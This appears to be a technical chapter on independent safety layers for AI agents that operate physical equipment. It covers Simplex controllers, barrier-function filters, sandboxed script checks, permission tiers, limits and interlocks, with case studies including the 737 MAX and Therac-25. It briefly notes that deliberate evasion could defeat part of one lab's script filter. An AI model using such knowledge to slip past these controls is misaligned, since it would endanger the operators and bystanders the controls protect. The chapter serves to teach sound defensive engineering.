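This test is stricter than checking whether the equipment is within its limits. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

The 10,000-litre tank from the earlier example shows how early the simple controller may have to act. Suppose the controller's only job is to close the inlet valve, which takes 15 seconds, and the tank gains up to 40 litres a second while the valve closes. The tank needs 40 × 15 = 600 litres of free space, so the valve must start closing by 9,400 litres. If the monitor checks every five seconds, the level can rise by another 200 litres between checks. The simple controller therefore has to take over once the level passes 9,200 litres, when the tank is still 800 litres from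 overflowing.

The monitor does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when the complex controller changes. This is useful with AI agents because companies often replace the underlying models. For the same reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for supervising systems built on large general-purpose models, whose behaviour engineers cannot fully verify in advance.

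Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was designed. Its secondary software uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

Simplex works only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one. The backup computer at Bellingham would have failed this requirement because it copied the main computer's database. The simple controller must also act in time and have a safe action available. A ground vehicle can usually stop, and an aeroplane may be able to circle.

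### A system that pilots could accept

Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighter aircraft that works this way, with a human pilot as the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

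The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers concluded from flight tests that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. The people who run an AI agent may react similarly to false alarms, as Taum Sauk's staff and Uber's engineers did when they added delays to their protective systems.

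If the complex controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may repeat the command that triggered the takeover, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Some systems therefore keep the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another variant, which reduces unnecessary takeovers by letting the simple controller pass some information to the complex one.

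### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches from one controller to another, and a sudden switch can wear out actuators or jolt passengers. A filter based on a control barrier function can make smaller corrections. The function converts the state of the equipment, written x, into a single number, h(x). Designers choose the function so that the safe region consists of all the states in which

h(x) ≥ 0

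The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant that the designers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the equipment stays in the safe region.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the condition a system must meet at the boundary of a region to stay inside it. The modern condition applies throughout the region, so the filter can act before the equipment reaches the boundary.

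Take a cart that is moving towards a wall at speed v and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is v² ÷ 4, so a suitable function is

h = distance to the wall − v² ÷ 4

At 2 metres a second, the cart needs 1 metre to stop. If the wall is 5 metres away, h is 4. If the cart now accelerates at u, h changes for two reasons: the wall gets closer and the braking distance grows. At this speed, the total rate of change is

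dh/dt = −2 − u

With a = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

−2 − u + 0.5h ≥ 0, so u ≤ 0.5h − 2

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 metres per second and an agent asks it to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The table shows how the filter responds at four distances.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Result of the agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 8 | 2 m/s² | The filter allows it |
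| 5 m | 4 | 0 | The cart keeps its present speed |
| 3 m | 2 | −1 m/s² | The cart brakes gently |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | The cart brakes fully and stops at the wall |

In each case, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one. If the agent had asked the cart to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared with the wall 3 metres away, the filter would have passed that command unchanged. A larger value of a delays the correction. With a = 1, the cart could keep its speed with the wall 3 metres away, but would have to brake harder afterwards. A real design would also add a margin so that the cart stops short of the wall.

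The function has to reflect what the equipment can do. If h were just the distance to the wall, a fast cart could have a positive h and still be unable to stop in time. Du and Chan suggest using such filters to correct a language model's commands before they reach the actuators, but someone has to find a suitable function for each machine. This is fairly easy for a cart and much harder for a process with many interacting parts.

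### From simulation to the road

The filter's guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the equipment. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested a barrier-function filter on a heavy truck following another vehicle. They defined h as the actual gap minus the smallest safe gap at the two vehicles' speeds.

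In simulation, the vehicles began 27.4 metres apart, travelling at 16 metres a second, and the lead vehicle braked hard. The truck's ordinary controller avoided a crash but let the gap become too small, while the filter kept the gap safe.

On a real truck, the same filter repeatedly failed to keep the required gap. The filter's model assumed that the truck responded to each command immediately, but the truck took time to respond, so its actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 metres per second squared.

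The researchers redesigned the filter to allow for errors of up to 4.5 metres per second squared and tested nine combinations of settings on the truck, three times each. Five combinations kept the minimum gap throughout. With the settings the researchers present in most detail, the gap always exceeded the minimum by at least 35 centimetres, but the truck followed 4.7 metres further back in steady driving. The mathematics guaranteed only that the gap would not fall more than 4.4 metres below the minimum.

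The trials did not test how well the filter would work with a faulty measurement of the gap, because the researchers sent the truck recorded data about the leading vehicle's movements to make each run the same.

### Two checks on data-centre cooling

AI systems controlled industrial equipment through filters before language-model agents existed. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from Google and its AI company DeepMind that controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. An earlier version from 2016 only made recommendations, which operators found too laborious to carry out by hand.

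Every five minutes, the newer system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in the cloud predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against safety constraints that the operators had written. It sent the best remaining actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again against its own constraints before carrying them out.

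These were two of eight safety mechanisms. Others monitored the system for violations and moved the cooling smoothly to a neutral state if one occurred. Operators could also switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time. As in Simplex, an older and better understood method of control was therefore always ready to take over.

The system improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. Google had kept it within a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings for safety. The results show that a filter can leave an AI system enough freedom to be useful. They are weaker evidence of safety, because Gamble and Gao, who worked on the project, do not report how many actions the two checks rejected or whether any of those actions would have caused harm.

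### Simulating an agent's script

The cooling system chose among actions that its designers had defined. A language-model agent can also write new programs, so a filter may have to check a whole program before it runs. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe such a filter in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. They built it for a laboratory at Duke University that traps ions (electrically charged atoms) and controls them with lasers.

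An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 writes scripts for the experiments, but it can communicate only with the filter. The filter first searches each script for forbidden kinds of code. It then runs the script in a simulation on a separate computer, which records every operation that the script would perform on the equipment. The filter compares each operation, such as setting a frequency or an output voltage, with limits that the operators have set for that device. There are three possible outcomes:

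- If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a permission and forwards the script.
- If any operation exceeds a limit, the filter blocks the script.
- If the script uses a device that has no listed limits, or the simulation cannot reach a result, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.

The agent can use the automatic permission only once, for a call with exactly the same contents. Wu and colleagues' EBL-Core offers similar protection, but the trapped-ion filter also checks what the script would do to the equipment.

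A person must approve operations that could cause irreversible damage. The filter always refuses scripts that operate the vacuum chamber's oxygen inlet valve or the valve's high-voltage supply. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, so an error in the filter could not give the agent control of the oven.

Within these limits, the agent wrote its own programs to cool the ions and calibrate the experiment. With repeated advice from an operator, it also cancelled magnetic interference from the mains electricity. This let an ion hold its quantum state for about 1.5 milliseconds, nearly ten times as long as before.

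The researchers tested the filter on a second installation, at the University of Maryland, with 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests. The filter rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, even when the excess built up over repeated steps. The researchers designed it to catch mistakes rather than sabotage, and their tests showed that deliberate evasion could defeat part of it.

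The filter also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set, without one false rejection. This matters because operators may bypass a filter that often blocks legitimate work. It is not evidence about dangerous scripts, though, and new kinds of experiment could still produce false rejections. Even if future scripts resemble the ones in the test, 631 approvals rule out only false-rejection rates above about

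3 ÷ 631 = 0.5%, or 1 in 210

### What the simulation leaves out

Wang and colleagues designed the filter to check only whether a script could push a listed device past its limits, not whether the experiment makes sense. A script can keep every voltage and frequency within bounds and still run a meaningless sequence of steps.

The operators also have to choose the right limits. If a limit is too high, the filter will approve a command that damages the equipment. Devices that are each within their own limits can still be dangerous together, as when several lasers contribute to one beam, so the operators have to add a limit on the total. If they later tighten a limit, they must cancel earlier approvals by hand.

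Another difficulty is that a script may choose its next step according to a measurement. The simulation assumes one fixed result for each measurement and so follows only one of the possible paths. Checking them all soon becomes impractical. If a script makes 20 measurements, each with two possible results that lead to different steps, the number of paths is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

The filter rejects scripts that it recognises as depending on measurements in this way. The calibration scripts fixed every operation in advance, so they did not need to choose operations based on measurements. Robots and chemical plants often do need to, because the right action depends on what their sensors detect. For such equipment, checking each command as it arrives, as Simplex does, is probably more suitable than checking the whole script once.

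The simulation also does not yet reproduce every feature of every device, so its record can differ from what the equipment would do. The same kind of problem made the truck's filter fail on the road.

### Permission tiers on a mirror-coating machine

The mirror-coating machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* has a different kind of filter, which combines permission levels with interlocks. The agent writes a recipe, a program that lists the steps for coating a mirror. The agent can reach the equipment only through 17 tools, which the control software divides into three tiers.

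| Tier | Tools it adds | What the tools do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Show the machine's state, rules, logs and past runs |
| Recipe | 4 | Check, upload, start or abort a recipe |
| Manual | 1 | Send a command directly to a device |

Each tier includes the tools of the tiers above it in the table. The agent had a key for the Recipe tier, so it could not command a device outside a recipe. The laboratory can also set a ceiling that no key can exceed. A permitted call must still pass the same interlocks as commands from the human operators' panels.

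The agent had to coat a mirror with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The researchers decided beforehand to accept an error of up to 3%. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 for the first attempt, which deposited nothing, and on Claude Fable 5.1 after that.

The first two finished mirrors had layer pairs about 20% too thick, mainly because carbon was building up 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After receiving the measurements, the agent shortened the time for each carbon layer from 133 to 104 seconds and lengthened the time for ruthenium. The error fell to 2.26%, and a second correction reduced it to 0.79%.

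The agent improved because the researchers measured each mirror with X-rays and gave it the results. It could not alter these measurements to make a poor mirror look good. The filter did not cause the improvement, because it had approved the inaccurate recipe too. This method works when a failed first attempt does little damage, so it would be a bad way to find the safe limits of a chemical reactor.

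The filter also missed other mistakes. One recipe ran to the end with no mirror in the holder, because an operator had forgotten to load one and the machine had no sensor to detect that it was missing. The base layer of ruthenium was about a third thinner than intended. While preparing the experiment, a researcher also found that the machine's configuration had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped, so the software could have approved a request for one gas and released the other. The researcher corrected the labels before the agent used the real machine.

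Penkov, the paper's first author, owns the company that sells the control software, which is a reason for caution about the paper's favourable findings. But the paper also lists 16 defects in the software, configuration and procedures around the agent, and states that nobody tested the safety layer against a deliberate attack.

### When the equipment's reply misleads

Several of those defects concern the interface that carries commands and readings between the agent and the equipment. They matter for any agent that operates machinery, because if it misunderstands the result of one command, it may choose the wrong one next.

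The control software replies as soon as it accepts a request, before the machine has acted. If an interlock then prevents the action, the refusal appears only in the event log. An agent that treats "accepted" as "done" may continue as if a valve had opened when it is still shut. The agent therefore needs to read the device's state after each command.

If the connection fails after the agent sends a command, the agent can't tell whether the machine carried it out. Repeating the command could be harmful. For example, if the command toggles a valve, sending it again could reopen a valve that the first command shut. The software that connects the agent to the machine therefore repeats only requests for information, and the agent has to check the machine's state before trying a command again.

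Some commands failed without any error message. In one case, the control software accepted a wrongly formatted command to a power supply and then discarded it. The caller treated the supply as on when it was off. An abort command returns success at once, but the machine takes about 30 seconds to shut down, and can take longer if a message is waiting for a person's response.

Readings can also be out of date. During the agent's first attempt to coat a mirror, the power supplies delivered no voltage, but their readings did not update, so the agent could not tell that the coating had failed to start. A researcher at the machine noticed and ordered the agent to abort. The alarm list was also misleading, because alarms stayed on it until an operator reset them, even if the problem had ended.

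Old readings can cause a filter to make errors, just as they can with an agent. Suppose the cart in the earlier example is moving at 2 metres a second and its position reading is half a second old. The cart is then a metre closer to the wall than the reading indicates. If the reading puts the wall 2 metres away, the filter calculates h = 1 and requires braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. The wall is actually 1 metre away, and only full braking will stop the cart in time.

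*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, therefore recommends monitoring the assumptions behind a filter, including the age of its readings and the accuracy of its model. Designers also have to decide what happens when one of these checks fails. If a part the F-16 system relies on has failed, the system does not take over and the pilot keeps control. The trapped-ion filter blocks the script and asks a person. The right response depends on the process, because refusing a command can itself cause harm.

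Checking commands cannot help if the agent stops sending them or the filter stops working. PhyAgentOS has a separate watchdog, a program that monitors regular signals from the other parts of the system and detects when one has stalled or lost its connection. The robots that PhyAgentOS controls also keep their own emergency stops and limits on joint position, force and speed.

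## Limits on range, speed, force and rate of change

A machine's own controller can hold every command within limits, whether or not a filter has checked it. Most limits are simpler than a filter because they only compare one number with another. The table applies the four main kinds of limit to the 10,000-litre tank from the earlier examples, which contains 6,000 litres and drains at 20 litres a second. In each case, an AI agent sends the command "open fully" to the inlet valve.

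| Kind of limit | Example | Result of the command | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range: caps the value | The valve never opens more than 33% | Inflow roughly equals outflow, so the level holds steady | The drain blocks, and the tank overflows in about 200 seconds |
| Rate: caps how fast the value changes | The valve opens by at most 10 percentage points a minute | The valve opens gradually | The valve keeps opening until the tank overflows |
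| Frequency: caps how often commands arrive | The controller accepts one command every 10 minutes | The valve opens fully, and the tank overflows in 100 seconds | One large command |
| Cumulative: caps the total effect | In any hour, the tank gains at most 3,000 litres | The controller stops the rise at 9,000 litres | The tank already holds 8,000 litres at the start |

The range limit works best here, but it also prevents the plant from filling the tank while the drain is running. A looser limit would let the plant fill the tank, but would eventually let the tank overflow. Designers therefore often combine several kinds of limit, as in Joo and Kim's Korean air-handling plant.

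### Slowing the tank's inlet

A controller enforces a rate limit by comparing each new value with the previous one:

|new value − previous value| ≤ R × Δt

Here R is the highest permitted rate of change and Δt is the time step between the two values. If R is 10 percentage points a minute and the controller updates the valve every 6 seconds, the valve can move by at most 1 percentage point per update. When the agent sends a command for 100%, the controller moves the valve toward that value one point at a time.

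Suppose the tank starts in balance, with 20 litres a second flowing in and out. The inlet passes 60 litres a second when fully open, so 10 percentage points correspond to 6 litres a second. The excess inflow therefore grows by 6 litres a second every minute, or 0.1 litres a second every second. After t seconds, the tank has gained

½ × 0.1 × t² = 0.05t² litres

It has room for 4,000 litres, so it overflows when t = √(4,000 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 283 seconds, compared with 100 seconds without the limit. At 283 seconds the valve is about 80% open and still opening.

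The extra three minutes help only if a person or an automatic system detects the problem. The water now takes 200 seconds to reach the high-level alarm at 8,000 litres. If the control room receives a reading once a minute, the alarm sounds after 260 seconds at the latest, which leaves at least 23 seconds to close the valve. Without the rate limit, the alarm could sound 10 seconds after the overflow began.

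The controller has to apply the rule at its own fixed time step. If it applied the rule only when the agent sent a command, an agent that waited 10 minutes could then move the valve 100 percentage points at once, from fully closed to fully open.

### Repeated activations on the Boeing 737 MAX

A limit on each action may offer little protection if the action can repeat. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed this way, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

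Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added this software because the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected how its nose rose and fell. MCAS monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, it pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

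Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took about nine seconds.

MCAS limited the size and speed of each stabilizer movement, but not the total movement. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that each activation moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of its current position. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to move the stabilizer back, MCAS reset when the pilot released them. Five seconds later, if the measured angle of attack was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

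If MCAS moves the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by only 1.5, each cycle leaves it 1 degree further out of position. After four cycles it has moved 4 degrees, nearly all of the 4.2 degrees available in that direction. The captain of the Indonesian flight countered the repeated movements for several minutes. The first officer then took over but made corrections that were too small, and the aircraft went into a dive from which the crew could not recover.

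MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Indonesian flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the other, so the software kept responding to a nonexistent danger. The software had permission to move the stabilizer, and each command stayed within its limit.

Boeing engineers had raised both problems. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* quotes a December 2015 email in which an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was counteracting his corrections, another engineer wrote that this was not a safety issue, except that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning the stabilizer would be badly out of position. Those at a meeting that month concluded that a redesign was unnecessary.

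Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds, long enough for a full 2.5-degree movement, and judged the result catastrophic. The crew of the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely, so recovery was possible, but this does not show that most crews would have managed it.

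The Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with redundancy, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). They also criticised the airline's maintenance and the pilots. Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker. According to the House Transportation Committee, that version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

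The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 with these changes to MCAS:

| Feature | At the time of the crashes | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single movement | 2.5 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | Possible while the measured angle stayed high | One activation each time the angle becomes high |
| Total movement | No limit | At most 2.5 degrees each time the angle becomes high |
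| Stabilizer position | Not considered | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough control |
| Sensors | One | Two, with MCAS disabled if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |

The limit on a single movement stayed the same. The new protection came from capping total movement, checking the stabilizer's position and comparing the sensors. An AI agent that repeats a command whenever an operator corrects it would need similar limits.

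### Speed limits in motor drives

Centrifuges and other rotating machines need a firm speed limit because the stress on a rotor rises with the square of its speed, so a rotor running 20% too fast is under 44% more stress. Factories usually control the speed with a motor drive, which adjusts the electricity supplied to the motor.

*Protecting an Industrial AC Drive Application against Cyber Sabotage* (Pentzin, 2013), a thesis written after Stuxnet, examines how drives could protect decanter centrifuges, which separate solids from liquids in industries such as mining and water treatment. It compares drives from ABB, Rockwell and Siemens and criticises all three, although Pentzin wrote it for ABB.

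Each drive had an ordinary maximum-speed setting, but by default the drives accepted changes to their ordinary settings over the plant's network without a login. The limit could therefore catch a mistaken speed command, but it was weak protection against any person or agent able to change that setting.

Pentzin recommends a standard safety function called safely limited speed. The drive holds the motor below a safe speed even if it receives a higher setpoint. If the motor exceeds that speed, the drive starts a safe stop, then stops turning the motor and lets the centrifuge coast to a standstill. A password can protect the function's settings. According to Pentzin, the function also satisfies the European requirement for a system that protects centrifuges from excessive speed.

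The protection is not fully independent, because engineers configure it with the same software as the rest of the drive. The drives also restricted passwords in ways that made them weak. Pentzin judges that a completely separate system that measures the speed and cuts the power would resist remote tampering better. However, the control room would receive less information about why the machine had stopped.

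Speeds below the maximum can also be dangerous. Every centrifuge resonates at certain critical speeds, and staying at one of them can damage it even if that speed is within the permitted range. Only two of the three drives could skip over chosen speed ranges.

False readings can hide that a machine is running at its limit, so Pentzin advises setting the limit at a speed the centrifuge can withstand for long periods, not just briefly. The thesis is based on manuals and tests of the drives, not on a centrifuge under attack, and the products have probably changed since 2013. But the thesis's distinction between an ordinary speed setting and a protected safety function still applies.

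### Keeping a robot at a safe distance

A safe speed for a centrifuge depends mainly on the machine, but a safe speed for a robot arm also depends on how close people are. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that person could reach it while it is moving. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the terms of the protective separation distance, which add up as follows:

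S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

The table applies the formula to values from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). The person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so braking takes 0.5 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
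|---|---|---|
| S<sub>h</sub>: the person's movement while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| S<sub>r</sub>: the robot's movement while it reacts | 1 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| S<sub>s</sub>: the robot's braking distance | 1² ÷ (2 × 2) | 0.25 m |
| C, Z<sub>d</sub> and Z<sub>r</sub>: allowances for a body part reaching past the sensor and for errors in the measured positions of person and robot | Fixed | 0.33 m |
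| S<sub>p</sub>: total | | 1.90 m |

The calculation also works in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives a formula for the highest safe speed at a given distance S:

v<sub>max</sub> = √(v<sub>h</sub>² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v<sub>h</sub>

where v<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking rate, T is its reaction time and C now stands for all the allowances together. With the values above, the robot may move at 1 metre a second when the person is 1.9 metres away, at 0.72 when the person is 1.5 metres away and at 0.32 when the person is 1 metre away. At 0.65 metres it must have stopped.

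Some systems use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. When someone is only in the warning field, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the protective field. If the protective field ended at 2 metres and the warning field at 3, the robot would run at half speed with a person 2.5 metres away.

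These limits are only as reliable as the values used to calculate them. If worn brakes halved the braking rate in the worked example, the required distance would rise from 1.9 to 2.95 metres, because the robot would travel further before stopping and the person would have more time to approach. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* warns that load, temperature, wear and dirty sensors all change these values during operation. In its example, a robot measured at 2 metres from a person has 10 centimetres to spare under the original assumptions but is 86 centimetres too close under the actual operating conditions.

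The assumed speed of the person matters just as much. For a small robot arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 metres a second, which gives a distance of about 0.35 metres. But ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety sensors, uses 2 metres a second for a reaching hand or arm, which would increase the distance to about 0.63 metres.

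*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies a barrier function to the smallest distance predicted between the robot and a person while the robot stops, rather than to their current distance. This prediction is harder for walking robots. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride, so engineers have to use the longest time they have measured. They must also allow for the robot walking towards the person.

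### Limiting the force of contact

Some robots work so close to people that contact is likely. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while moving, but only slowly enough to keep the force below a threshold for injury or pain. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* converts the force limit into a speed:

v<sub>max</sub> = (F<sub>max</sub> ÷ √k) × √(1/m<sub>r</sub> + 1/m<sub>h</sub>)

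F<sub>max</sub> is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m<sub>r</sub> and m<sub>h</sub> are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose the limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 and 40 kilograms. The robot may move at up to about 0.34 metres a second. If it picks up a load that raises its effective mass to 20 kilograms, the safe speed falls to 0.26 metres a second. A controller that does not account for the load would let the robot move too fast.

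A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a deep cut if the robot is holding a knife, because the blade concentrates the force on a tiny area. A language model that chooses what the robot picks up can therefore make a force limit inadequate without exceeding it.

### The 2025 robot standard

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 its installation and use. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, Part 2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, previously separate guidance on robots that work near people.

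*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the new standard with the 2011 edition. The formula for separation distance is now in an annex that forms part of the requirements. The standard also links separation monitoring more explicitly to functional safety, so the sensors and controls that enforce the distance must meet reliability requirements. Another annex gives guidance on measuring contact force and pressure in worst-case tests.

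The revision divides robots into two classes. Class I covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and the requirements for their controls are less demanding. Class II covers all others, which IBF Solutions expects to be the vast majority. Manufacturers have to test the maximum force of a Class I robot with a specified method.

Part 1 of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has clauses on monitoring speed limits, on limiting stopping time, stopping distance and the space in which a robot can move, and on how people set the values of safety functions. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists cybersecurity among the additions to the standard, to the extent that it affects the robot's safety.

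### Changing, combining and overriding limits

One of the drives in Pentzin's comparison could block network changes to its settings but still let software read them. An agent connected to such a drive could see the maximum speed but not raise it. Read-only access also suits an agent that advises on limits. The software in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where people stand and proposes new protective fields, which it compares with the existing ones for cost, speed of work and use of space. Such proposals could make a cell safer and more efficient, but a qualified person should check them before anyone applies them, because a worker may later stand where the data showed nobody.

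Limits can also fail in combination. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* describes a robot arm on a moving base, whose speed limit has to account for the base's movement. If the arm and the base each move towards a person at 1 metre a second, the arm approaches the person at 2. With the same reaction time and braking rate as before, the required distance rises from 1.9 metres to 3.65. The new standard requires manufacturers to explain to installers how to apply the limit to the combined movement, which the magazine describes as difficult but possible.

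In an emergency, a limit can prevent the action that would stop the harm. Suppose the tank's inlet has to close as slowly as it opens. An operator who starts closing the valve the moment the water reaches 8,000 litres, after 200 seconds, needs another 200 seconds to bring the inflow back into balance, during which the tank gains 2,000 litres and fills to the brim. If the operator reacts even a second later, it overflows. A frequency limit can cause the same problem. If an agent is allowed one command every ten minutes and uses it to open the valve fully, it cannot close the valve before the tank overflows.

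Designers can avoid this by limiting the valve's speed only in the dangerous direction, so that it can still close at full speed. They first have to know which direction is safe, which varies between processes. A valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor, for example, may need to open quickly in an emergency.

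## Interlocks, emergency stops and mechanical protection

Limits restrict the values that an AI agent may command, whereas interlocks, like those on the mirror-coating machine, respond to the physical condition of the equipment.

An interlock has four parts. The table shows one that would protect the 10,000-litre tank from the earlier examples.

| Part | In the tank |
|---|---|
| Condition sensed | A float rises with the water and opens an electrical switch at 9,000 litres |
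| Logic | If the switch is open, the inlet must be shut |
| Forced action | A separate shut-off valve on the inlet pipe closes within 5 seconds |
| Reset | The valve stays shut until someone inspects the tank and presses a button beside it |

Suppose the tank holds 6,000 litres and drains at 20 litres a second when an agent opens the inlet fully. The tank gains 40 litres a second, so the water reaches the switch after 75 seconds. While the shut-off valve closes, the tank gains at most

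40 × 5 = 200 litres

and the level peaks at no more than 9,200 litres. Even if the drain is completely blocked, the tank gains at most 60 × 5 = 300 litres. The result is the same whether the command came from an agent, a tired operator or an intruder, because the float switch does not receive commands.

The reset matters because the agent's command is still in effect. If the shut-off valve reopened whenever the level fell below 9,000 litres, the tank would repeatedly fill and trip the switch without anyone looking for the cause.

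### Kinds of interlock

Some interlocks, called permissives, prevent a machine from starting until certain conditions are met. A permissive might keep the tank's pump from starting while the maintenance hatch is open. Other interlocks, called trips, stop a machine that is already running, as the float switch does. If a worker opens the hatch ten minutes after the pump starts, the permissive won't stop it, so the hatch needs a trip as well.

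The logic of a hardwired interlock is built from switches, relays and wires. In a software interlock, a float switch might send a signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), whose program determines whether a valve closes. Software can combine many readings and show the control room what triggered it. But anyone who can edit the program can weaken the interlock, as the contractor at Taum Sauk did, and a programming error can disable it.

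Many hardwired interlocks act when they lose power. In the tank, a spring pushes the shut-off valve closed, and an electromagnet holds it open as long as current flows through the float switch. Rising water, a broken wire, a blown fuse or a power cut will each stop the current and close the valve. If the valve needed current to close, a broken wire could leave the tank unprotected for months without anyone noticing.

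This design stops the filling at every power cut, and it does not protect against a stuck float, which keeps the current flowing and the valve open. For a valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor, the spring usually has to push the valve open instead, because losing the water is the greater danger.

### The Therac-25

The best-known evidence about replacing hardware interlocks with software comes from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Three of the patients died from the overdoses or their complications. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

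The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target, and a filter then evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the machine produced the larger current without the target and filter in place, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

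The older Therac-20 had the same two modes. Its designers had added a computer to a machine that already worked without one and kept the existing protection. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks checked other parts of the machine. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

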